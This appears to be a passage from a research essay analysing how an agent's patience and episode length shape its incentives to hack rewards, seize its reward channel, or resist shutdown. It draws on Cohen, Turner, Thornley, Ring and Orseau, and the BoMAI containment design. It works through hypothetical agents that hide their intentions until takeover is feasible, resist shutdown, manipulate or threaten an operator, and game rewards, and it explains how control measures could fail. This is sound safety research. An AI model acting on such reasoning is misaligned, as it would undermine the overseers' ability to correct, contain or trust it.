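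Shapiro and Stiglitz use the condition to explain why firms pay higher wages than they need to fill their jobs. When wages are higher, a dismissed worker loses more. In the three-choice model, adding 1 to both the honest reward and the hack's reward would lower the hacking threshold from 0.8 to 0.67. Doubling every reward would leave the threshold unchanged, since the gain from hacking and the loss from being caught would both double. The deterrent is the difference between the honest reward and what the agent gets after the monitor catches it.

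That difference disappears if a dismissed worker can find an equally good job immediately. Shapiro and Stiglitz show that everyone would then shirk. An agent that starts each episode with a clean record is in much the same position near the end of each one.

### When the agent knows which step is last

So far the model has had no fixed end. Now suppose the agent doesn't discount, but its reward stops counting after a known number of steps. We can find its best plan by backward induction, solving the last step first and then working back to the start.

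On the last step, a hack earns 3 and work earns 1, and the agent has no later reward to lose if the monitor catches it. With two steps left, a hack earns 3 plus half of the 3 available on the last step, or 4.5, compared with 4 for working first and hacking afterwards. With three steps left, the agent has more later reward to lose, so it works.

| Steps left | Hack now | Work now | Better choice |
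|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Hack |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4 | Hack |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.5 | Work |
| 4 | 5.75 | 6.5 | Work |
| 10 | 8.75 | 12.5 | Work |

The agent therefore hacks only in the last two steps. Better monitoring could deter the hack on the second-to-last step. But even certain detection would not deter the hack on the last step unless the penalty extended beyond the episode or the monitor cancelled the reward from the hack.

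If the agent never seizes control, an episode of N ≥ 2 steps is worth N + 2.5 to it. Seizing control from the start is worth 5(N − 20), because it leaves N − 20 steps that yield an average of 5 each. At 25 steps, seizure is worth 25 and the honest plan with two final hacks is worth 27.5. At 26 steps, seizure is worth 30 and the other plan 28.5. The agent therefore seizes control if the episode has 26 steps or more. It does so immediately because each step of delay would lose 5 in controlled reward and gain only 1 from work.

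*Scheming AIs* (2023) makes the same argument on a larger scale. If any seizure of the reward process is at least six months away, a model that wants reward only within a shorter episode has no reason to attempt or support one. This protection weakens as developers train on longer episodes, which they may want to do to prepare models for long tasks.

No fixed episode length makes the agent entirely honest. Shorter episodes also end more often. If the agent starts every episode with a clean record, it hacks an average of 1.5 times per episode, because the monitor catches the first hack half the time. Over 1,000 steps, this comes to 60 hacks with 25-step episodes and 150 with 10-step episodes. Shortening episodes from 26 steps to ten would prevent seizures but increase the number of hacks.

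An unpredictable end prevents these final hacks. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of being the last, whatever the agent does. Episodes still average ten steps, but the agent's situation is the same at every step, as if it had a discount factor of 0.9. That discount factor lies in the honest band, so the agent never hacks. If the agent can tell when the end is near, however, the final hacks return.

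Fudenberg and Maskin describe a more severe version of the end-of-episode effect. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known, fixed number of rounds, both players defect in every round. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so the threat to defect then deters nobody in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the three-choice model, this reasoning stops after two steps because the monitor's penalty doesn't depend on what the monitor would gain by imposing it. Fudenberg and Maskin also note that people often cooperate in long but finite games. One explanation is that a player may suspect that the other would punish them even when doing so leaves the punisher worse off, as an automatic monitor does.

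### Language models told when a game may end

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested whether language models respond to uncertainty about when a game will end. They had models play in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments against each other and simple programmed strategies. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. In the prompt, they gave the model the chance that the match would end after each round and told it to maximise its total score.

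Against an opponent who defects forever after one defection, the threshold for cooperation with these payoffs is a 1/2 chance that the game continues. The tournaments used 10%, 25% and 75% chances of ending, so the chances of continuing were 90%, 75% and 25%, and only the last fell below the threshold.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
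| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts. It defected in one case and wrote that the 25% chance of the game ending was a reason to seek points in the short term. OpenAI's model did the opposite, cooperating most when it had the least reason to. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, where the most successful players gained copies after each phase, Gemini grew from two copies to 16 out of 24 and OpenAI's model died out.

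Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with small models that are now old, and the models' opponents used a mixture of strategies, so the threshold of 1/2 is only a rough guide. Defecting in a game also differs from tampering with a reward. But the results show that two models given the same information about the horizon can respond in opposite ways, so an incentive calculated from the horizon may not predict what a given model will do.

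### Impatience and the risk of being switched off

Impatience and the risk of shutdown favour quick hacks in the same way, just as a higher interest rate and a higher quit rate both encourage shirking in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model of workers. But impatience and shutdown risk have very different effects on the incentive to seize lasting control of the reward.

In this example, an impatient agent has γ = 0.9405 and no risk of shutdown, while a threatened agent has γ = 0.99 and a 5% chance of shutdown at each step. Because 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, both give the same weight to a reward from ordinary work, whether it is ten or 100 steps away. Successfully seizing control of the reward would end the threatened agent's risk of shutdown.

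| | Impatient agent | Threatened agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of honest work | 17 | 17 |
| Value of hacking until caught | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Value of a 20-step seizure | 25 | 147 |
| Longest seizure worth attempting | 26 steps | 55 steps |
| Lowest R that makes a 20-step seizure worthwhile | 6.8 | 1.15 |

Until the seizure succeeds, both agents have a discount factor of 0.9405 per step, so a reward 20 steps away has a weight of 0.29 for each. After it succeeds, the impatient agent's discount factor stays at 0.9405, and a reward of 10 per step is worth 168 to it at that point. The threatened agent no longer faces a risk of shutdown, so its discount factor rises to 0.99 and the same stream is worth 1,000. Halving both values for the chance of failure and multiplying by 0.29 gives 25 for the impatient agent and 147 for the threatened one.

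The threatened agent therefore values the seizure mostly because it lets the agent stay on. If a seizure were certain to succeed, this agent would spend 20 steps on it even if its reward stayed at 1 per step, since 29 is more than 17. The impatient agent would gain nothing from such a seizure and would lose 20 steps of reward.

The equivalence between discounting and a constant risk of shutdown breaks down here. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, prove the equivalence by multiplying the probability of every transition by the same survival factor, whichever action the agent takes. A seizure that prevents shutdown changes that factor. (If the agent is unsure how large the risk is, its discounting takes a different form and its preferences may reverse over time.)

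No test of how an agent trades early reward against late reward can distinguish a short-sighted agent from a patient one at risk of shutdown, as long as neither can affect that risk. An agent that looks short-sighted in ordinary work may therefore be patient but at risk of shutdown, and its incentive to seize control may be about six times as large as its behaviour suggests.

Raising the risk of shutdown is therefore a poor substitute for lowering γ. If seizure did not affect the risk, a 7% chance of shutdown per step would make an agent with γ = 0.99 prefer work to seizure. When seizure ends the risk, the agent prefers seizure until the chance reaches almost 20%. By then it has so little future reward to lose that it prefers hacking to work, so it switches directly from seizure to hacking. No level of shutdown risk makes this agent work honestly, whereas an agent with γ between 0.8 and 0.923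 does.

Elliott Thornley has proved results about shutdown that do not depend on reward tampering. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates one of them for an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under the theorem's conditions, an agent that prefers its prospects with the button unpressed reliably prevents anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent doesn't mind the act of interfering itself, so its patience doesn't affect the choice.

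Patience does matter if an agent has to give something up to interfere. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes an agent that tries to discover facts. A useful agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. But it would then also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. Thornley considers training impatient agents a promising approach, but points out that impatience also makes them less useful. In the three-choice model, too, an agent with γ = 0.9 would turn down an honest project that meant giving up its reward for 20 steps and then receiving 5 per step forever.

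The threat of shutdown also affects when an agent acts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI planning to tamper would wait until it had a workable plan for taking over, because humans might otherwise discover the tampering and shut it down. Until then, it might seek ordinary reward only to avoid suspicion. Suppose that waiting 50 steps raises the chance of a successful seizure in the three-choice model from 1/2 to 9/10. For an agent with γ = 0.99 and no risk of shutdown, working honestly for 50 steps and then seizing control is worth 485, compared with 409 for seizing control now. During those 50 steps, it would behave exactly like an agent in the honest band.

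*Can the AI afford to wait* argues that waiting may be risky for an AI, which could lead it to try to seize power sooner, while it is less capable. With a 5% chance of shutdown per step, waiting is worth 28 to the same agent, while seizing control now is worth 147. The agent therefore does better to act now, even though the attempt is more likely to fail than a later one.

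## How does patience affect what an agent does to keep control of its reward?

In the three-choice model, an agent that seizes control of its reward keeps it forever. A real agent could lose control again if people repaired the reward channel, cut the power or switched the agent off. It might therefore keep spending time and resources on protecting its control. How much it spends depends on how far ahead it counts reward.

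### An agent that learns where its reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent that learns its goal from reward can never tell whether its designers wanted what the reward measures or the reward itself. Michael Cohen discussed the argument's six assumptions in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

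Cohen's example is a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. The first assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person would. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that its reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward equals the number that reaches the camera. The two hypotheses make the same predictions until something comes between the box and the camera.

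The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally when it is uncertain, weighing what it gives up to learn something against the value of knowing it. The third is that it has no overwhelming bias against the camera hypothesis. Cohen accepts that some agents would have this bias. For a program that has only played chess, "winning earns reward" is far simpler than a theory involving the Earth, a computer and a simulated chess game. But an agent that does useful work in the real world already needs to understand cameras and computers, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

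The fourth assumption is that the agent can test the hypotheses without giving up much reward. For example, it could hold a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the number on the paper, which would refute the box hypothesis. The agent would then try to control what the camera sees.

The last two assumptions are about whether the agent can succeed. The fifth is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions probably has some way to take lasting control, unless there is a theoretical reason it can't. The sixth is that an advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including the people trying to stop it, if winning is possible. Cohen concludes that the agent would take over the world and use all the energy it could get to build a "fortress" around its reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*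 says the competition for energy would leave people none for things like growing food.

### Which assumptions need a long horizon

An agent with any discount factor can form hypotheses about its reward and be open-minded about them. Patience first matters when the agent decides whether to test them. In Cohen's example, an agent that considers one of two hypotheses a billion times more likely than the other, and cares only about its next five rewards, should not run the test.

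Suppose honest work earns 1 per step, the agent gives up one step's reward to run the test, and confirming the camera hypothesis would let it earn 2 at every later step. If the agent gives that hypothesis a probability b, it loses 1 by testing and gains bγ/(1−γ) on average, so the test is worthwhile if the effective horizon is longer than 1 + 1/b steps. This is 11 steps if b is one in ten, 101 if b is one in 100, and about a billion if b is one in a billion.

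Cohen agrees that myopia casts serious doubt on the assumption that an agent gives up little by running a test, because a test takes up a larger share of the time a myopic agent cares about. But this protection is limited. Cohen points out that a myopic agent can still learn from its whole past, because how far ahead an agent cares is separate from how much experience it learns from. If a passer-by once blocked the camera, the agent could learn what the test would have shown without running it.

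A short horizon also weakens the assumption that the agent can take lasting control, since the agent may not have time to do so. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent would take over the world if it optimised only the next hour of reward.

Whether an agent needs to take over at all depends on its patience. The podcast's host suggested that an agent could more easily hack the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut the agent down, perhaps the next day, so the hack would be a poor way to get maximum reward forever. A shutdown the next day wouldn't matter to an agent that cares only about the next few minutes.

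Cohen has two main concerns about myopia as a remedy. First, many developers will want agents that plan over long periods, and will build them unless something stops them. Second, nobody knows how long a horizon is safe, and pushing that limit makes Cohen nervous. If a clock determines when the agent's reward stops counting, the agent might break the clock. The designer would then have to consider how long breaking a clock takes, which could be much less time than seizing control of the world.

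### What better security is worth

Suppose a seized reward channel pays 1 per step, and after each step the agent has a chance δ of losing it for good. The channel is then worth

1/(1 − γ(1−δ))

The table shows what the agent gains by reducing δ from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The last column gives the longest time it would spend building the necessary defences if it earned nothing in the meantime and still faced the 1 in 1,000 risk.

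| γ | Value at 1 in 1,000 | Value at 1 in 10,000 | Value multiplied by | Steps worth spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 9.99 | 1.008 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 99 | 1.09 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 909 | 1.8 | 298 |
| 0.9999 | 909 | 5,000 | 5.5 | 1,549 |

At γ = 0.9, the extra security raises the channel's value by less than 1%, and the agent would not give up one step of reward to get it. At γ = 0.9999, it makes the channel 5.5 times as valuable, and the agent would go without reward for about 1,500 steps to get it.

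Discounting acts like a chance of 1−γ per step of losing the reward channel. At γ = 0.9, that chance is 1 in 10, so a further 1 in 1,000 risk of losing control at each step hardly matters. At γ = 0.9999, it is 1 in 10,000, and the risk of losing control is ten times as large. Removing a risk of δ per step would multiply the value of control by 1 + γδ/(1−γ), which is roughly 1 plus the number of times the agent could expect to lose control within one effective horizon.

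Under this formula, an agent that discounts future reward eventually gains little from more security. At γ = 0.9999, reducing the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies the channel's value by 1.8, but a further reduction to 1 in a million adds only 9%. For an agent that does not discount, the expected total is 1/δ, so every tenfold reduction in risk makes the channel ten times as valuable.

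On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen describes such an agent, which would act to raise its chance of maximum reward for the next million years from 1−10⁻⁶ to 1−10⁻⁷. If failure means no reward, the improvement is worth about 11 months of maximum reward. For an agent whose discount weights added up to one day, it would be worth less than a tenth of a second.

These figures limit how much an agent would give up for security, but it would still take any security that required giving up nothing. Cohen notes that people see using energy as a drawback, while an agent that only maximises reward has no reason to. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* describes an agent that starts a second program, a "helper agent", to secure the reward channel. If the first agent kept collecting reward in the meantime, it would gain from the helper's work even at γ = 0.9. The gain would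 be under 1%, but damage to anyone else would not reduce the agent's reward.

### The delusion box

The difference between taking control and keeping it also appears in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagine a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations, including its reward, before receiving them. They consider idealised agents with unlimited computing power and present their results as informal arguments rather than theorems.

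Their reward-maximising agent gives equal weight to every reward within the next m steps and none to later ones. It isn't sure at first that the box exists. If P is the probability it assigns to the box and r̄ is the average reward it expects without using one, it will use the box once

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

For r̄ = 0.8, this is a probability of about 83%. The horizon m does not appear in the condition because the box works immediately and the agent gives up nothing by using it. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore has as much reason to use the box as one that looks a million steps ahead.

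Impatience can even make the box more attractive. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets a single reward for reaching a goal, and the value of that reward halves with each step of delay. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal honestly but could fake success with three observations. Faking it saves seven steps, so the agent will use the box if it considers the box's existence more likely than (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. If the reward's value fell by only 1% per step, that threshold would be 93%.

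In the second part of the paper, the agent's own code is part of its environment, so something else could overwrite it. Ring and Orseau analyse a simple case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always sets the reward to 0. The original agent uses the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step, and the box doesn't hide the rest of the world from it. Its reward is then 1 exactly when its code is intact. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code.

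The horizon now matters because it determines which threats the agent takes into account. With m = 10, the agent would do nothing about a threat 20 steps away, even if it could easily prevent the threat now. It would respond only once the threat was 10 steps away, when it might be too late. With m = 1,000, it would prepare much earlier.

A long horizon does not by itself make an agent use the box. Ring and Orseau also describe a knowledge-seeking agent that values only what it will have learned m steps from now. However large m is, this agent doesn't keep using the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it made up.

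### Giving up reward to stay switched on

An agent can also lose its reward if someone switches it off. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* shows that more patient agents will give up more to prevent this. The result assumes only minimal patience, meaning that in at least one case the agent accepts less now in return for more later.

The proof combines two preferences. Suppose an agent would rather get 4 now and 12 at the next step than 6 at both steps. Suppose it would also rather get 6 at both steps than get 6 now and then be shut down. If its preferences are consistent, it must prefer 4 followed by 12 to 6 followed by shutdown, so it will give up 2 now to avoid being shut down. An agent that would rather be shut down will instead give up something now to bring about its shutdown.

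With exponential discounting, an agent that expects a reward of 1 at every later step unless it is shut down will give up at most γ/(1−γ) of reward now to prevent the shutdown. This limit is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. If the agent had seized a channel that gave it 10 per step, each limit would be ten times as high. A patient agent with a seized channel therefore has the strongest reason to resist shutdown.

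Thornley's theorem also assumes that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley is exploring agents that are neither indifferent between being shut down sooner and later nor prefer one to the other. If this works, an agent could be patient about its task and still have no reason to sacrifice anything to delay shutdown.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove about patience

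Cohen's argument and the delusion box concern agents that pursue reward or some other specific goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask instead what would be best for most goals an agent might have. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

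Here V*(s, γ) is the highest return the agent can get from state s under a given reward function. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot affect. The factor (1−γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step, so that values for different discount factors can be compared.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of 1/2 at every γ, because the agent gets one random reward forever. If the agent can choose between two states and remain in either, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. If the agent can instead stay where it is or visit another state, but must come back for a step after each visit, the power is close to 2/3 for γ near 0 and falls to 7/12, or about 0.58, at γ = 1. A very impatient agent values a brief visit to a good state as much as permanent access, and it can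 likewise value a quick hack as much as lasting control of the reward.

The action that gains the most power can therefore change with γ. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that impatient agents might tend to gain short-term power and very patient ones long-term power. It also proves that at γ = 1 no action gains more power on average than staying put, where that is possible. A fully patient agent loses nothing by waiting, so it keeps all its long-term options by staying put.

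Some of the theorems by Turner and colleagues hold for every γ from 0 to 1, so they apply even to impatient agents. If one action leads to a copy of all the options that another offers, and possibly to more, then under certain conditions the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second. The comparison covers all the ways to rearrange any given reward function's rewards among the states. But this result requires exact symmetries that few environments have.

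The results for γ = 1 apply much more widely. An agent with γ = 1 maximises its average reward in the long run, so only its long-term outcome matters. Shutdown leaves it in one state for ever, while staying on usually keeps many others reachable. In Pac-Man, for example, the agent can reach thousands of long-term outcomes if a ghost doesn't kill it right away, so most reward functions favour staying alive. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents with γ = 1 would generally avoid shutdown.

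Turner and colleagues extend part of this to slightly less patient agents by proving that power is a continuous function of γ, so it doesn't jump as γ reaches 1. If one action gains strictly more power than another at γ = 1, it also does so when γ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the environment, and 0.99 might not be enough. The proof only covers which action gains more power, and they leave the connection to which action is optimal for future work. They only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources.

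Gaining power is not always optimal, even at γ = 1. In one small environment in their paper, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, and the second for two thirds. Power is an average over reward functions, so a few with large gains can raise it even if most favour something else.

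The theorems do not predict what a trained agent will do. They assume optimal behaviour in a finite, fully observable world, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned behaviour is rarely optimal. Designers also choose reward functions deliberately rather than at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about how it will behave. For an agent known to want a high number in its reward channel, calculating the value of control directly, as in the security example, is more informative than averaging over other goals it might have had.

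### Would a trained agent pursue reward at all?

The calculations about seized channels assume that the agent wants reward. Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, disputed this assumption in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The host of Hear This Idea put the objection to Cohen with an analogy. If a breeder always breeds from the dog in each litter that does best at some task, then after many generations the dogs may be excellent at it without knowing or caring that anyone was selecting them. Training could likewise produce an agent that does what training reinforced but has no interest in the reward channel. Such an agent would have no reason to defend the channel, however patient it was.

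Cohen replies that this cannot work for every task. For example, an agent might face a series of unfamiliar video games and play each one 50 times. To do well, it would have to work out from the score what counts as success in each game, test its guesses and then act on what it has learned. Cohen considers this strategy the same as pursuing reward and expects an agent that has learned it to try it elsewhere, but grants that an agent trained only on chess could win without it.

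The objectors also point out that people learn from reward signals in the brain but do not devote their lives to maximising them. Cohen answers that people are a poor comparison because they have innate drives too, such as sexual attraction, and so are not pure reinforcement learners.

The video game example is a good reason to think that some capable agents will treat a reward signal as evidence of what they should do. It is a much weaker reason to think that they will care about reward in the distant future. Success in those games requires planning over 50 plays, and training on them would not distinguish an agent that cares about the next 50 plays from one that cares about the next million years. If each play counted as one step, the tenfold reduction in risk would make a seized channel only about 4% more valuable to an agent with an effective horizon of 50 steps, and the agent would give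 up just two steps of reward to achieve it. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models pursue reward, and over what span.

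## Can ending the episode remove the reason to seize the reward channel?

Michael Cohen worried that nobody knows how long a horizon is safe, and that an agent might break the clock that ends its episode. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an earlier design that relies on a door instead. Its agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), works in a sealed room, and its episode ends before anyone can open the door. Nobody has to estimate how long the agent would need to seize the outside world, because it can influence that world only through the door, and by the time the door opens it has received all the reward it is trying to maximise.

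### A room whose door ends the episode

The agent runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts at most a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses a button to leave early, the door unlocks only after the agent has received a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

At the start of each episode, the agent uses everything it has observed to pick the most probable model of its world. It then follows the plan that this model predicts will earn the highest expected sum of rewards in the current episode. It doesn't discount rewards within the episode and gives no weight to rewards in other episodes.

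Such an agent has nothing to gain from power outside the room. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the operator has given every reward that counts. In a causal influence diagram, no path runs from an action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode. Sending the operator out early to do something for the agent would reduce its reward. If it expects 0.8 per step and has 60 steps left, it would lose 48 in expected reward.

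The agent also needs a safe way to learn. In some episodes a human mentor chooses all its actions, and the agent asks for the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from those episodes. Cohen and colleagues prove that the share of episodes the mentor controls falls towards zero and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

An agent with a short horizon can therefore still do well at tasks that fit into one episode. Longer projects need people to carry the work between episodes. In the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen (2019) suggests that a cancer researcher could ask the agent for a research proposal, test it outside the episode, and return with the results for another episode.

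All this requires a room that no information can leave. The proposed room is a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum in each gap. The computer sits in a concrete wall, where the operator can read the screen but can't reach the hardware. If air leaks into either gap, sensors erase the computer's memory and set off explosives. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford to build it.

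### Rewards that someone could change later

When the door opens, the rewards for the episode are numbers in a computer's memory, so they could still be changed. Cohen and colleagues point out that an advanced agent could consider two hypotheses, that its reward is the number the operator enters or that it is the number the computer has stored. As with the magic box and the camera in Cohen's later argument, the agent can't tell the two apart from experience if nobody has ever altered the memory.

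Under the second hypothesis, ending the episode offers no protection. The agent could trick the operator into starting a process, after the operator leaves the room, that changes the stored rewards to 1. The change would come after the episode, but the new values would still count as the episode's rewards. Since the agent doesn't discount, it wouldn't matter whether the process took a day or ten years. An agent that cares about only a single episode could have as much reason to plan far ahead as a very patient one.

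A reader of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* raised a variation on this, in which the agent might write something that leads people to rerun the same episode many times, mostly with high rewards, so that its own run is probably one with high reward. Cohen replied that this belief has the same form as the belief about stored rewards, because both plans require the operator to leave the room and act.

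The agent acts on its own model, which may contain a path from its actions through the outside world to its reward even if no such path exists. Cohen and colleagues conclude that good properties in a causal influence diagram don't guarantee good behaviour.

### A penalty for using memory

The agent can't tell from ordinary experience which hypothesis is right, so its initial beliefs (its prior) have to favour the harmless one. BoMAI's prior does this by penalising models that need a lot of memory during an episode.

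Each model is a program that reads the agent's actions and outputs predicted observations and rewards. It can produce output only during an episode, when it has a limited number of memory cells. Between episodes, its memory is unlimited. Each extra cell a model needs during the episode multiplies its initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1.

A model in which the reward is whatever the operator enters can represent the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, then use unlimited memory to compute what happened outside. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, explain that limited memory is enough during the episode because the room's contents have a limited number of possible configurations.

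To predict the rewards of the current episode, a model in which the stored number is the reward has to compute how the outside world will respond to the agent's actions, and do so within the limited memory. If this takes 100 more cells, then, other things being equal, the model's initial weight is lower by a factor of about 38,000 when β is 0.9 and about 10³⁰ when β is 0.5.

### What the theorem proves

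Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. They assume that any non-benign model that predicts the agent's future experience almost perfectly needs more memory than the true model (the Space Requirements Assumption). Given this assumption, they prove that the agent will eventually use only benign models, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

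The proof combines the assumption with two results. First, the model the agent picks eventually predicts the results of the actions the agent actually takes almost perfectly. Second, if β is small enough, the agent very probably stops picking models that need more memory than the true one. Once both hold, the agent picks only benign models, because by the assumption any model that is accurate but not benign would need more memory than the true one.

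| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The true model is among those the agent considers | Assumed |
| No information leaves the room during an episode | Assumed, with a proposed design |
| Nobody has tampered with the computer | Assumed |
| Accurate models that aren't benign need more memory than the true one | Assumed, with weak evidence |
| The agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor | Proved from the first assumption and a similar one about the mentor |
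| The agent eventually uses only benign models | Proved from the assumptions, for small enough β |
| The agent is safe before that point | Argued informally |

The evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption comes from ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard. For each task, Cohen and colleagues found the smallest neural network among the entries that scored above the median. The widest layer had 8 to 24 units in tasks with two to four state variables, and 400 or 1,600 units in tasks with 24. This suggests that larger environments need larger models. The comparison doesn't test whether modeling a room and its surroundings takes more memory than modeling the room alone, and Cohen and colleagues suggest testing that next.

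The assumption is also open to doubt, because the true model has to predict the room correctly whatever the agent does, while a rival only has to be accurate about the actions the agent actually takes. A rival could save memory by modelling untried actions badly and use that memory to model the outside world. The assumption rules this out, but nobody has proved that it can't happen.

Making β smaller penalizes memory more harshly, which also lowers the true model's initial weight, because that model needs memory to represent a room with a person in it. The agent would then need more evidence before it adopted an accurate model, and the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes.

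The agent might be dangerous in the meantime. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This seems plausible, but learning this doesn't rule out the stored-reward hypothesis, which is about changing rewards the agent has already received.

A reader of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* argued that a theorem about behavior in the limit is weaker than it looks. Whenever the agent acts on a false belief that tampering will increase its reward, it sees the result and the false model loses weight. The agent can make this mistake only a finite number of times, so it would eventually stop even without a special prior. Cohen replied that the prior is meant to keep the result from depending on the agent trying dangerous things first. They were discussing a draft with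 a different prior, but the criticism applies to any guarantee that holds only eventually.

### The operator is still in the room

The operator enters the reward and so is part of the reward channel. The agent can influence the operator throughout the episode. The agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only if the operator can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones. Wei Dai, a forum reader, asked whether even a benign agent would manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could. Cohen agreed that nothing guarantees what happens to the operator.

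The box therefore limits how long a seizure can last but doesn't prevent one. If the agent wins the operator over at step 10 of 100, it can collect the maximum reward for the other 90 steps. Dai thought that hypnosis, or something like it, would probably be the agent's best strategy if the episode and the agent's answers were long enough, and suggested limiting both. The episode's length still matters, but the designer now has to estimate how long it takes to manipulate a person instead of how long it takes to seize power outside the box.

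Another reader concluded that the agent would never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator. Cohen expected manipulation to be hard compared with most tasks, and proposed a second person in the room who watches the operator and can end the episode. Cohen argued that designers can keep making such adjustments because a failure would not be catastrophic. Dai was less sure, because whenever designers block one kind of manipulation, the agent might find another, and one of these might do lasting damage outside the room. For example, the operator might leave with a bad but very persuasive idea and spread it. Cohen considered a catastrophe unlikely because the agent wouldn't have chosen the idea for that effect.

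The penalty for opening the door also distorts the agent's answers. In Dai's example, the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, the agent will say no, because the operator would otherwise leave and the agent would lose its remaining reward. Dai suggested having the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode, which would remove the agent's reason to keep the operator in the room as long as possible.

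The agent might also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues think this threat would not be credible, because the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could do nothing after leaving.

They also describe a variant meant to inform the operator instead of merely convincing them. At the end of an episode the operator predicts some event, and the agent gets more reward if the prediction turns out to be right. The outcome becomes known only after the door opens, so ending the episode is not enough to protect the reward, and the agent might have a reason to influence the outcome. To prevent this, they have the agent predict outcomes as if its actions couldn't affect them.

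Paul Christiano, another reader, objected that answers that look good to a person may not be good enough when other people use less restricted AI advisers. Like a low discount factor, the box removes some useful long-term work along with long-term tampering.

### A limit that moves with the agent

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent with a receding horizon, which runs indefinitely but always plans only N steps ahead. Holtman expects three benefits. The agent won't start plans whose rewards are all more than N steps away, which makes it easier to oversee. Mistakes in how its reward function values the distant future do no immediate harm. And if people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

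The three-choice model shows another advantage. An agent that doesn't discount and faces a known last step hacks in the last two steps of its episode. Holtman's agent also plans to hack in the last two steps it can see, but it replans at every step, so it never reaches those two steps. If it always looks between three and 25 steps ahead, it works honestly forever. If it looks 26 or more steps ahead, it starts seizing the reward channel immediately, just as it would in an episode of that length.

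A moving limit is weaker against a seizure that raises the reward in stages. Suppose a seizure has three parts, each of which takes ten steps without reward. The reward per step rises from 1 to 3 after the first part, to 7 after the second and to 15 after the third. If we ignore hacks, an agent that looks 20 steps ahead will start the first part, because ten steps at 3 give more reward than 20 steps at 1. When it finishes, it again looks 20 steps ahead. Over those steps, the second part gives a total reward of 70, compared with 60 for stopping there. The third part later gives 150, compared with 140 for stopping after the second.

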